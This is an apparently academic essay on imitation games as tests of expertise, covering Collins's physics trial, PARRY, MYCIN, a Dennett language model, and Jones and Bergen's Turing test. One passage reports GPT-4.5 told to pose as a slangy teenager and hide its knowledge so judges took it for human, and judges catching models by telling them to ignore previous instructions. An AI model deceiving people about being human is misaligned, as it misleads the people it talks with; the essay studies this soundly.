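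Arsal and colleagues suggest that the blind speakers had trouble because they had never seen. A sighted person can close her eyes and learn a little about blindness, but a person blind from birth has no way to try out sight. This agrees with Dreyfus's view that understanding depends on bodily experience. Alternatively, conversation may have taught the blind speakers little about this subject. Sighted people talk a great deal about colours, faces and films, but rarely explain how they cross a road. If so, the result counts against the assumption that blind people gain all of sighted people's practical understanding by living among them, but does not show whether they could learn how sighted people cross roads from enough conversation about it.

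Sighted pretenders in Cardiff also had to answer whatever a blind judge chose to ask, while these pretenders gave only one uninterrupted account, which probably made it easier to pretend to be blind. The order of the tasks may have mattered too, since the blind speakers gave their genuine account first and the sighted speakers gave their imitation first.

Sighted judges could tell blind pretenders' accounts of seeing from genuine ones, but blind judges could not do so reliably. Collins and colleagues had assumed that judges without the relevant expertise would produce higher pass rates, and this comparison supports them.

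The mobility specialists scored higher than other sighted people at recognising a false account of blindness, with a d′ of 0.68 against 0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Arsal and colleagues conclude that the specialists' insight appears no better than that of other sighted people. With only 39 specialists, the safer conclusion is that the study did not settle whether the specialists are better.

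### How many judges a test needs

The same caution applies whenever judges fail to detect a pretender. Suppose nine judges, the number who marked Collins's answers in the physics trial, must each choose between two players, with no "don't know" allowed. If none can tell the difference, each has an even chance of being right, so eight or more will be right about 2% of the time and seven or more about 9%. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs at least eight right guesses to conclude that the judges can detect the pretender.

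Now suppose that the judges can detect the pretender well enough to be right 75% of the time, as would happen if half of them recognized her and the other half guessed. The most likely result is seven right guesses, one short of the threshold. The panel reaches eight only about 30% of the time, so the test usually misses a fairly large difference. With 23 judges, the threshold is 16 and the test detects the same ability about 80% of the time, a level that researchers commonly aim for.

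Even a test of that size cannot show that two players are alike merely by finding no difference. To show that, the researcher has to set a limit on the rate of correct guesses she is willing to ignore, and then show that the true rate is below it. If she sets the limit at 60% and exactly half of the judges guess right, she needs about 68 judges to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, using the usual normal approximation, or 76 using an exact calculation. If four of nine judges guess right, the true rate could still be almost 75%.

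The number of judges needed rises steeply when they do slightly better than chance. The blind pretenders in Cardiff had a pass rate of 86%, which corresponds to judges guessing right 57% of the time in a forced choice. With that result, it would take more than 700 judges to show that the true rate of right guesses was below 60%.

Wellyanto and colleagues had a similar difficulty when friends and colleagues of one author tried to tell the author from a language model imitating the author's messages. They chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.26). But judges who are right 65% of the time would also be expected to choose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. The researchers say their study was only large enough to detect large effects, and they do not base their conclusions on these rates.

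Pass rates from small samples look especially erratic because changing one guess from wrong to right alters both terms in the numerator. In a panel of nine, one changed guess moves the pass rate by 22 percentage points. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) describes plans to repeat runs many times in Cardiff to find a sample size at which identification ratios would vary little between runs. Collins and colleagues later suggested, as a rule of thumb, that pass-rate differences of 10 to 15 percentage points are statistically significant with samples of 200 dialogues.

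Adding judges to one transcript only partly solves the problem of sample size. If 76 physicists read the same seven answers from one pretender and one non-pretender, their guesses show how hard those answers are to tell apart, but not how the pretender would have done with different questions or against a different physicist. Collins and Evans's analysis of the blindness trial treated all the guesses as independent, although some people served in several roles. Arsal and colleagues instead used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual judges, speakers and accounts.

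An imitation can also have a high pass rate when judges can tell it from the real thing but mistake which is which. *A Turing Test for Crowds* (2019) describes an experiment in which people watched six pairs of videos, each with one real crowd and one simulated crowd, and tried to pick the real one. They averaged 1.6 right out of 6. Yet more than 40% of them (154 people) got either none or all six right, when guessing would have produced about 12 such people. Zero was by far the most common score, so many viewers had separated the real crowds from the simulated ones perfectly but taken the simulated ones for real.

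An average score of 1.6 out of 6 would give a pass rate of about 147%, which looks like a success for the simulation. An imitation game could also produce such a result if judges expected a real practitioner to give tidy textbook answers and the practitioner wrote hurried, impatient ones. Researchers can check for this by having each judge assess several pairs and seeing whether she is consistently wrong.

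### Questions, partners and style

The choice of questions can greatly change the pass rate. Collins and colleagues tested this in Granada, where students played games in which men pretended to be women and women pretended to be men. In some games a single judge wrote the questions, and in others a group of four discussed them first. New pretenders then answered all the questions, and a new panel of 130 individual judges marked the dialogues. Among female judges, the pass rate was about half as high for group-written questions as for those written by individuals. The difference was also significant among male judges, and a second round of group games six months later gave broadly similar results.

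Collins and colleagues think that group members pooled their knowledge and dropped idiosyncratic questions. The pretenders in both conditions came from the same student population, so the pass rate evidently depended on the questions as well as on how well the pretenders understood the other sex. The researchers conclude that games can be meaningfully compared only if their protocols are similar.

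Similar pass rates can also come from different kinds of questions. In games where straight men pretended to be gay, the pass rate was 65% in Cardiff and 58% in the Polish city of Wrocław. The share of questions about personal history was almost twice as large in Wrocław, while the share about preferences or specialised knowledge was about twice as large in Cardiff, so the two groups of pretenders succeeded at somewhat different tasks. In a scientific field, a pretender might do equally well on questions about established results and on questions about what to do when an experiment fails, but most scientists would be more impressed by the second.

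The non-pretender affects the result too. If a real surgeon gives vague answers because she is tired or dislikes typing, even a mediocre pretender may look better. Arsal and colleagues avoided direct comparisons partly because a judge who has to choose between two answers may be choosing between two poor ones. Payment can give the non-pretender a reason to try. Wellyanto and colleagues paid $5 each to the judge and the real person when the judge was right, and $10 to the impersonator when the judge was wrong. Matching the pretender with several non-pretenders also helps, so that one weak non-pretender can't decide the outcome.

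Style can expose even a pretender who understands the subject well. In the street-crossing study, blind people's genuine accounts averaged 338 words, while sighted people's imitations of them averaged 184. A judge who knew nothing about blindness could have done fairly well by calling the longer accounts genuine, which may help explain why sighted judges detected those imitations at all. But length partly reflects substance here, because a person who actually crosses roads without sight has more to describe. Sighted people's genuine accounts averaged 85 words and blind people's imitations of them averaged 77, so length cannot easily explain how sighted judges caught the blind pretenders.

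Researchers can edit out spelling habits and other signs of background, as Collins and Evans say they did in the physics trial, and tell the judges to concentrate on substance. Editing makes the test fairer to an outsider who knows the field but writes like a sociologist. Too much editing could also remove evidence of expertise, because a practitioner's choice of detail, or her impatience with a badly framed question, may be part of what she knows.

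Finally, an average can combine very different performances. A group pass rate of 50% could mean that judges were right about each pretender 75% of the time, or that they always caught half of the pretenders and could only guess about the rest. Anyone hiring one of the pretenders as an adviser would need to know which was true. The same problem arises within a single dialogue. A pretender may answer six routine questions convincingly and fail the only one that requires difficult technical judgement, and a judge who weighs the dialogue as a whole may still take her for a practitioner.

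## A sociologist among gravitational-wave physicists

Most imitation games compare groups, but the best-known one tested one person. Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, during his doctorate. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to almost every conference and workshop they held. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2017) recalls that he still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. But he thought he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements, and decided to find out whether physicists would agree.

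### Seven questions and nine judges

The test took place by email. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and the sociologist Harry Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine other physicists from the field then read both unlabeled sets of answers and had to say which was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

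Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, reproduces three of the questions. One asks whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky. Another asks whether a metal bar and the mirrors of an interferometer keep moving after a burst of waves has passed. The third imagines an interferometer whose end mirrors carry equal and opposite electric charges, and asks whether a radio wave could affect it in the same way as a gravitational wave. Collins is unlikely to have heard such an odd arrangement discussed in conversation. In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he said he had never met the questions before and they gave him a fright, but he found he could work out the answers. If so, he was reasoning from what he knew about detectors, as he had done with Barish, and not just repeating what physicists had told him.

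The score is:

Identification ratio = (0 − 2) ÷ 9 = −0.22

The pass rate is therefore 122%. This doesn't show that Collins sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did, because only two judges made a choice, and two people tossing coins would both be wrong a quarter of the time. If the other seven had been made to guess, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 44%, if all seven were right, to 200%, if none were. Nine judges are also too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell the two players apart.

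Many people heard a different result. Nature reported the test in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and the online magazine Slate later compared it to a famous hoax. Two blog posts about the Slate article, *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006) and OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, reported that seven of the nine experts picked Collins. But in Collins's own account, seven were undecided, and *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the same month as the Nature article, reported the same.

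Rivelles gives another count, in which seven physicists chose Collins, one chose the real physicist and one could not decide. He also describes a panel of eight researchers, mainly from the humanities, in which five chose the real physicist, two chose Collins and one could not decide. His count of the physicists might be compatible with Collins's if most of them leaned towards Collins but were too unsure to be counted as choosing him. But Collins, whose account is first-hand, mentions no such leanings.

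The correct count matters because seven physicists who couldn't choose are better evidence that the answers were hard to tell apart than seven who picked Collins would be. If seven had picked him, they would probably have noticed a difference between the two sets of answers and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, like the viewers who took simulated crowds for real ones.

### The rules that protected Collins

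Collins and Evans list four restrictions on the test. The questioner could not ask mathematical or algebraic questions, or personal ones such as who a player's doctoral supervisor was and what he wore. The organisers edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Collins told Scientific American that he needed such limits because he did not claim to be good enough to pass for a physicist without them.

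The restrictions on personal questions and style are easy to defend. A sociologist has no physics supervisor to describe, however much he knows about detector noise. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend, because mathematics is part of physics. Collins and Evans argue that physicists don't use it when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many physicists don't need it at all. The reviewer of their book in Physics World found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer suggests that experimenters may leave detailed theoretical calculations to theorists and still use a great deal of mathematics.

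A reader of the OpenScience post argued that if Collins understood gravitational waves as well as a researcher did, then people don't need the mathematics to understand them. Collins replied that this was "exactly right" and might turn out to be the most important point of all. But the test can't establish this, because the rules ensured that none of the seven questions Collins answered would require mathematics.

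The post itself contained the opposite complaint, that no scientist would be surprised that a talented and interested amateur could answer qualitative questions about a field. Collins answered that fully trained research scientists from outside the field had not managed to do this. He later collected more evidence on this point.

### The 2015 test

By 2015 Collins was going to only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much his expertise had faded. B. S. Sathyprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff who had helped with the original test, wrote eight new questions. One asked whether analysts could separate two overlapping signals that arrived a second apart from identical pairs of neutron stars. Another asked what it would mean if detectors ran for five years and found nothing, even though a star had exploded in our galaxy and astronomers had seen 200 short gamma-ray bursts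 in that time.

Nine people answered eight questions each: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins. The markers saw the answers to each question in a separately randomised order. They gave an answer four points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, three if the writer seemed to understand it, two if the answer was unconvincing, and one if the writer did not seem to know the subject. They did not have to guess who was who. Each respondent could score between 8 and 32.

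| Who answered | Marked by 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 physicists from outside the specialty | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

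The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins 25 points, against an average of 27 for their own colleagues. He averaged 3.1 points per answer, a little above the score for "understands", while physicists from other specialties averaged 2.4 and social scientists 2.1. Collins treats 25 and 27 as similar because the gap between him and the other two groups is much wider. That is reasonable, but the table gives only the average of the three specialists, so it does not show whether any of them scored as low as he did.

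The wide gap also eases the doubt that judges in the original test might have failed because the questions were too easy. In 2015 judges of the same kind gave clearly lower marks to people who did not know the field. Those people included trained physicists who worked in the same department as specialists. The best of them told Collins that he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review and policy committees, and articles at the level of Scientific American, and that the questions about noise made some sense to him because he was an experimental astronomer. His group still averaged only 19. This supports Collins's answer to OpenScience that general scientific ability is not enough.

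The comparison depends on very few people, however. Collins designed, took, marked and reported the 2015 test, and a colleague at his university set the questions. He published the results that count against him, including a serious mistake, but someone with less at stake might have chosen different questions or different people to compare him with.

### Markers who know less

The less the markers knew about gravitational waves, the less they could tell the respondents apart. The totals the specialists gave ranged from 17 to 27, a spread of 10 points. The spread was 7 points for the social scientists who knew Collins's work and only 3 for the two who didn't. Those two gave the social scientists who had answered the questions as many points as the gravitational-wave physicists. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool because all experts look the same to them. Two social scientists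 are a tiny sample of the public, but the decline is what we would expect if judges need to know a field to recognise knowledge of it.

Collins later asked two more physicists to mark the answers, one in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics, both from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. On average they gave the gravitational-wave physicists 22 points and every other group, including Collins, 18. But one marker gave every group between 17 and 19, which Collins calls close to random, while the other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25, Collins 19 and everyone else 18.

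Collins finds this second set of marks puzzling, as the only one that clearly separates him from the specialists, and he suspects that style played a role. If he is right, his answers contained some sign that he was not a physicist, which the specialists either missed or ignored because they were focusing on the physics. Rivelles's figures for the humanities panel would also fit this explanation, because people who can't assess the physics have little except style to go on. But five right guesses out of seven could easily be luck.

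These marks are some evidence against the Physics World reviewer's view that a physicist from another specialism would make a better referee than someone like Collins. Collins gave the specialists 23, the other physicists 13 and the social scientists 11, so he separated specialists from outsiders much more sharply than either of the two extra physicists did. Marking an answer is a little like refereeing, since both involve judging someone else's technical work. However, a paper contains far more mathematics and data than a short written answer, so a physicist's training might count for more in refereeing.

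### An answer ten years out of date

Collins thinks that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one. In his own case, his marking revealed more than his answers did. The specialists gave his answers 25, which hardly suggested that anything was wrong with his knowledge, but he gave himself 28 and the specialists only 23. He marked his own answers highly because he still agreed with them. He was not deliberately favouring himself, since he did the marking four months after writing his answers and recognised only two of them.

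When he reviewed the low marks he had given the specialists, he found that he had marked one answer carelessly and misunderstood two others because his knowledge was out of date. He estimates that with his old level of contact he would have given the specialists about 25. The most revealing mistake concerned the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector with very cold equipment. The question was which sources of noise these two features would reduce.

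Part of the answer is gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors as matter moves nearby. Collins believed they came mostly from wind, which changes the density of the air above the detector. If so, putting the detector a short distance underground would avoid much of the problem. He thought this was the most important reason for building underground, and that the physicists had the answer wrong.

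After many inquiries he discovered that he was the one who was wrong. His view had been correct a decade earlier, when he was more deeply involved in the field. Since then physicists had found that the effect of the air was small and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the earth's surface, which change the gravitational pull on the mirrors as they pass. Builders would have to go much deeper to escape the ripples.

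Collins calls this an iconic example of what happens when someone stops mixing with a field's members. But he could have found the correction by reading. He quotes a 2000 article in which physicists blamed tides and weather, and a 2011 article in which they named seismic surface waves as the dominant source. Someone who had read the 2011 article but never met a gravitational-wave physicist could have answered this part of the question better than he did. Recent reading would not have replaced everything he had lost, though. He says he could repair his technical gaps with a few emails or a short conversation, but would need years to rebuild his domain discrimination, which is his sense of whom in the field to take seriously.

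The mistake also shows how a judge can fail. If Collins had judged an imitation game, he might have taken a physicist for the pretender because the physicist's answer was more up to date than his own. A panel of practitioners can make the same error when a question falls outside the part of the field they follow closely.

Marking is also an imperfect test of understanding, because people can evidently recognise a good answer without being able to write one. The two markers who knew Collins's work ranked the groups in the same order as the specialists did, although social scientists with that background scored only 17 when they had to answer the questions. Good answers may be easier to recognise because they tend to be more specific and more assured, so a harder marking test would include answers that are specific, assured and wrong. Collins accidentally took such a test when he marked his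 own account of gravity gradients.

### Passing without calculating

None of the eight questions in 2015 asked for a calculation, but one came close. It asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if the laser were ten times as powerful. A person can answer in words that the extra light reduces shot noise, which matters most at high frequencies, but also pushes harder on the mirrors, which adds noise at low frequencies. Someone who remembers that the effect of shot noise falls with the square root of the power can add that sensitivity at high frequencies improves about threefold. But an experimenter deciding whether to buy the laser also needs to know the frequency below which it would make her own detector less sensitive, and Collins could not have done the calculation to find it.

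The physicist Alan Sokal, who had once hoaxed a humanities journal with a nonsensical paper about physics, told *Nature* that he was struck by Collins's skills in physics. In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins quotes him as adding that a sociologist who wants to explain how cultural and scientific factors shape a science needs knowledge "virtually, if not fully, at the level of researchers in the field". Collins replies that he found he could do his own kind of sociology without being able to contribute to the physics. They disagree about how much physics a sociologist needs, but neither claims that the test made Collins a physicist.

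In Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, Collins says that he occasionally made suggestions to the physicists over lunch or coffee, and that on "one extraordinary occasion" they took one up. A person who can only talk about a field may therefore have an idea that its practitioners can use. But the physicists had to recognise that the idea was worth pursuing and carry it out themselves.

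## Machines questioned by expert judges

Specialists can test a machine against another specialist in three ways, and people often treat success in any of them as passing a Turing test. In live questioning, a judge talks to both and chooses each question based on the last answer. In a choice between finished texts, the judge reads answers that someone else collected and says which came from the machine. In blind marking, the judge scores work for quality without knowing who produced it, and may not know that a machine took part.

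In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University tried versions of all three on PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. PARRY did very well when psychiatrists had to pick it out from transcripts, but much less well when they rated particular features of its conversation.

### A program that imitated a paranoid patient

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY matched each sentence an interviewer typed against stored patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number for anger, a physical threat raised another for fear, and a third number, for mistrust, depended on both. The program then used the three numbers to choose a reply from a stored list. If anger was high, for example, it might answer "Do you know what you are doing?"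 A strong version had a set of delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version gave only hints of suspicion.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports the first trial, in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient by teletype. The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages but not that it might be answering them. The researchers withheld this because they had found that judges who expect a program ask questions to expose it and neglect the illness. After each reply, the psychiatrist rated the interviewee's paranoia from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists, also unaware of the program, read transcripts of the interviews and rated them in the same way.

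Of the 41 psychiatrists, 20 rated the human patient as more paranoid, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid and 6 gave both the same score. Colby and colleagues took this fairly even split as evidence of a good simulation, but it combines results for two versions of PARRY that the psychiatrists rated very differently. They rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient 11 times and less paranoid twice, and the weak version as more paranoid 4 times and less paranoid 18 times. The trial succeeded in that the researchers had wanted the versions to differ, but it does not show that either version was about as paranoid as the patients. The comparison also used few patients, one of whom gave at least half of the human interviews.

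Colby and Hilf then sent 100 psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and asked them to identify which came from a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since psychiatrists might know too little about computers to recognise one, the researchers sent the same transcripts to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right. With only 41 answers, the true rate for psychiatrists could be as high as 66%, so they may have had a moderate ability to spot PARRY.

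PARRY's role gave it a great advantage, because psychiatrists could read its mistakes as symptoms. When one interviewer asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Judges might not excuse such mistakes in a program imitating a surgeon. The interviewers also did not try to catch a machine, because they did not know that one was involved.

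To check how much the identification result showed, Colby tested a version of PARRY that gave its usual replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said (*Validation*, draft book chapter, 1974). Sixty-nine psychiatrists compared its transcripts with those of patients, and 34 (49%) correctly identified which were which. Colby concluded that a test is probably weak if such a poor model can pass it. The Cardiff researchers later guarded against this problem by including pretenders whom they expected to fail.

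Colby preferred to ask psychiatrists to rate twelve separate features, and PARRY clearly differed from the patients on several. It scored higher for failing to understand language, disordered thinking, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, and lower for delusions. The random version scored higher still on the first three. Psychiatrists could evidently see differences between the transcripts without knowing which differences indicated a machine. Sample size may explain part of the contrast between the two tasks' results, because Colby sent the rating task to 400 psychiatrists and the identification task to only 100.

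Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves. They said PARRY would not pass such a test.

### Picking out the real Dennett

Fifty years later, experts judged a much more capable imitator, though again they only read its answers. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without selecting the best ones. Judges then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

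The researchers predicted that experts on Dennett's work would pick Dennett's answer 80% of the time, but the 25 experts averaged 51%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, while lay participants were near chance. Either a specialist's knowledge of Dennett helped very little, or many of the blog readers also knew his work well.

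The Cardiff formula would give a misleading result here because it assumes two players. With 51% right and 49% wrong, the identification ratio is 0.02 and the pass rate is 98%, nearly what random guessing between two players would give. Judges who guessed among five answers would produce a pass rate of 160%. The experts' score is what we would expect if they recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and otherwise guessed. On that assumption, they would be right about 69% of the time with only two answers to choose from.

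The experts could detect the model, though far less reliably than the researchers had predicted. The experts might have done better if they could have replied to it, since a model that can write one good paragraph may not be able to defend it through several rounds of objections.

The test also concerned one man, Dennett, rather than a whole field. Experts on Dennett know his opinions and phrasing, and stylistic cues such as the use of first names helped judges identify his answers. A model could therefore discuss the philosophy of mind competently and still fail because it did not sound like him, or it could imitate his style while reasoning badly.

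### Prescriptions without names

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. An earlier evaluation had not been blind, and the specialists in it had disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second evaluation that hid the source of each recommendation.

A physician who did not know how the program MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put all the prescriptions into a standard format and sent them in random order to eight specialists at other institutions, who did not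 know that one prescriber was a program. These specialists first wrote their own prescription for each case, then marked each of the ten others as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

The markers accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, which is too small a gap to rank them. Nobody has to guess anything in this design, so there is no chance level to compare scores with, but the range of human scores serves a similar purpose. Most of the specialists scored well above the student, so the markers were evidently responding to medical competence.

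The highest score was only 65%, partly because the markers disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the markers had done, but the other four had added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Yu and colleagues also had a firmer standard, because doctors had eventually identified the cause of each infection. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable cause, while the student's failed to do so in three cases. In a field where the correct answer isn't established later, the markers' opinions might be the only evidence.

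MYCIN was almost the reverse of Collins. It did one part of the specialists' work about as well as they did, but it could not have talked with them as a colleague. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped pioneer such programs, wrote in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) that they sometimes performed at a world-class level but that none of them would pass Turing's test. Grading only the drug and dose does not show whether the prescriber could discuss a patient who got worse overnight.

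### Lay judges and a teenage persona

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used live questioning, but their judges were not specialists in a field being tested. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as judges and human players. In each five-minute game, a judge texted a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had only eight messages.

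OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played under two sets of instructions. The first told it to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. With these instructions, judges chose it as the human 36% of the time. The second set added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used some slang, left out full stops, mostly answered in fewer than five words and did not claim to know much about the world. With this persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, and its pass rate on the Cardiff scale rose from 72% to 146%.

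The model was the same in both conditions, so the persona must account for the difference. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person. But judges gave reasons about style more often than any other type. Most games included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. If judges decide largely by style, a machine with a convincingly casual style can beat a real person who types stiffly. As part of the persona, the model was also told to hide its knowledge. This probably helped, because judges tended to be right when they picked a player as human for not knowing something.

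The same persona would ruin the model's chances with a panel of physicists. A better one might be a busy colleague who answers briefly and admits what she has not checked. But this persona could also hide weaknesses, because brief answers give the judge less to examine. Researchers can instead remove most differences of style with a standard format, as Yu and colleagues did. This was easy for prescriptions but would be much harder for a long technical discussion.

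The judges' background seems to have mattered too. When Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, played with the persona, online participants chose it as the human 65% of the time, while undergraduates did so only 45% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with other students, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. Collins and Evans would expect this, since the students were questioning members of their own group. But even the students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time.

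Knowing about language models, by contrast, did not consistently help. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines.

### Better than a person, or the same

The table compares how often judges were right in the trials that asked them to identify a player.

| Trial | Judges | What they did | Right by guessing | Actually right |
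|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY (Colby and Hilf) | 41 psychiatrists | Chose between two transcripts | 50% | 51% |
| PARRY (Colby and Hilf) | 67 computer scientists | Chose between two transcripts | 50% | 48% |
| PARRY with random replies (*Validation*) | 69 psychiatrists | Chose between two transcripts | 50% | 49% |
| Dennett model (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*) | 25 experts on Dennett | Chose among five answers | 20% | 51% |
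| GPT-4.5 without persona (Jones and Bergen) | Students and online participants | Questioned both players live | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona (Jones and Bergen) | Students and online participants | Questioned both players live | 50% | 27% |

Judges who were right only 27% of the time had noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and a person but misread it, like the viewers who mistook simulated crowds for real ones. If they had reversed their choices, they would have been right 73% of the time.

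In 1968, the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed a test that would count such a result against the machine. As Colby and colleagues recount, judges first try to tell men from women by their typed answers, and are right perhaps 70% of the time. A program then secretly takes the men's place, and it succeeds only if the judges are still right about 70% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the program is "too male", and if only 55%, it is not male enough.

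Rating a machine's answers highly is also different from being unable to tell them from an expert's. If specialists had accepted 95% of MYCIN's prescriptions and about half of everyone else's, MYCIN would have been clearly better and also fairly easy to pick out. Even if the marks had been equal, specialists might have recognised MYCIN because it made different mistakes from the physicians. Alignment researchers might likewise rate an AI's answers above their colleagues' and recognise them at once by their thoroughness. If they could not pick out its answers, the AI might still overlook the same problems as their colleagues.

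### Feigenbaum's test

None of these trials had specialists question a machine live and try to identify it, and none used alignment researchers as judges. Feigenbaum had proposed a live test with specialist judges in 2003. The organisers would choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a member of the US National Academy would question a computer and a fellow member from the same field without knowing which was which. The judge could pose problems and ask for explanations and theories, as she might with a colleague. Feigenbaum did not exclude mathematical questions, whereas Collins's rules had.

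He wanted to test the quality of a machine's reasoning, which he thought computer scientists understood much better than the broad everyday knowledge that Turing's game requires, so he let the organisers restrict the conversation to the technical language of the field. That restriction would also rule out some of the questions that best expose a language model but don't show whether it understands astrophysics. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were most often right when they said something bizarre or told the player to ignore its previous instructions.

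Feigenbaum's standard for success was lenient. The computer would pass if the judge in just one of the three fields could not reliably identify it. Suppose each judge made a single guess and had an 80% chance of being right. At least one of the three would be wrong about 49% of the time, so a computer that judges usually identify would pass almost half its tests. However, Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different pairs of Academy members, which would make passing by luck less likely.

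If a computer learned by reading a field's new literature, he also wanted it to take the test every two years to check that it was keeping up. A test like that might have caught Collins's outdated belief about gravity gradients.

Feigenbaum saw that a machine could also fail by being far more intelligent than people. Judges could easily tell it from an Academy member because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had reached but that stood up to questioning. A judge's correct guess is therefore hard to interpret without knowing her reasons. She may have recognised the computer because it misunderstood a basic point about her field, or because it answered a question that nobody in the field could.

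## Whether a language model learns what an immersed outsider learns

If language alone can teach a practice, as Collins and Evans think, a language model could acquire interactional expertise without having a body or ever running an experiment. It should be a good candidate, because it learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Collins still doubts that models acquire what he acquired among the physicists. He can't attribute the difference to the missing body, so he has to show that models learn from the wrong language or learn it in the wrong way.

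### Learning from the internet

Socialisation is the process of absorbing a group's ways by living in it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, divides it into three stages. Children first learn their native spoken language and basic moral ideas in the family. At school they learn to write and meet some technical concepts. At university or in an apprenticeship, they learn a specialist's language and skills. A language model misses the first stage and most of the second, because its training begins with written text.

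Collins thinks that families and research groups teach well because they limit what a newcomer hears. Parents call a rattle "rattle" every time, so the child learns that the world is stable and that a description can be true or false. Scientists at a research frontier work in small groups whose members trust one another and share assumptions. A model, by contrast, takes in every opinion on the internet and calculates which words are likely to come next. Collins says this works brilliantly for learning English, since nearly everyone online writes it fluently, but badly for learning facts. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

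Collins does not think consciousness would solve the problem. He imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The baby would be conscious but would have no guidance about what to read, and he expects it would never form a stable picture of the world.

Models do get some guidance, however. Developers select the training text, and people then rank a model's answers so that further training favours the better ones. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, because it corrects the model after most of its learning. He offers no experiment showing that late correction can't replace early restriction, and sometimes it evidently can. When Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne asked 18 models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, all answered no. The models avoided the kind of mistake Mbeki made about AZT. Collins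 and Thorne attribute the models' success to a consensus in the written record, or to developers who corrected the answer by hand. They may be right, but someone who asked a model about vaccines would still have got the specialists' answer.

### Talk that nobody writes down

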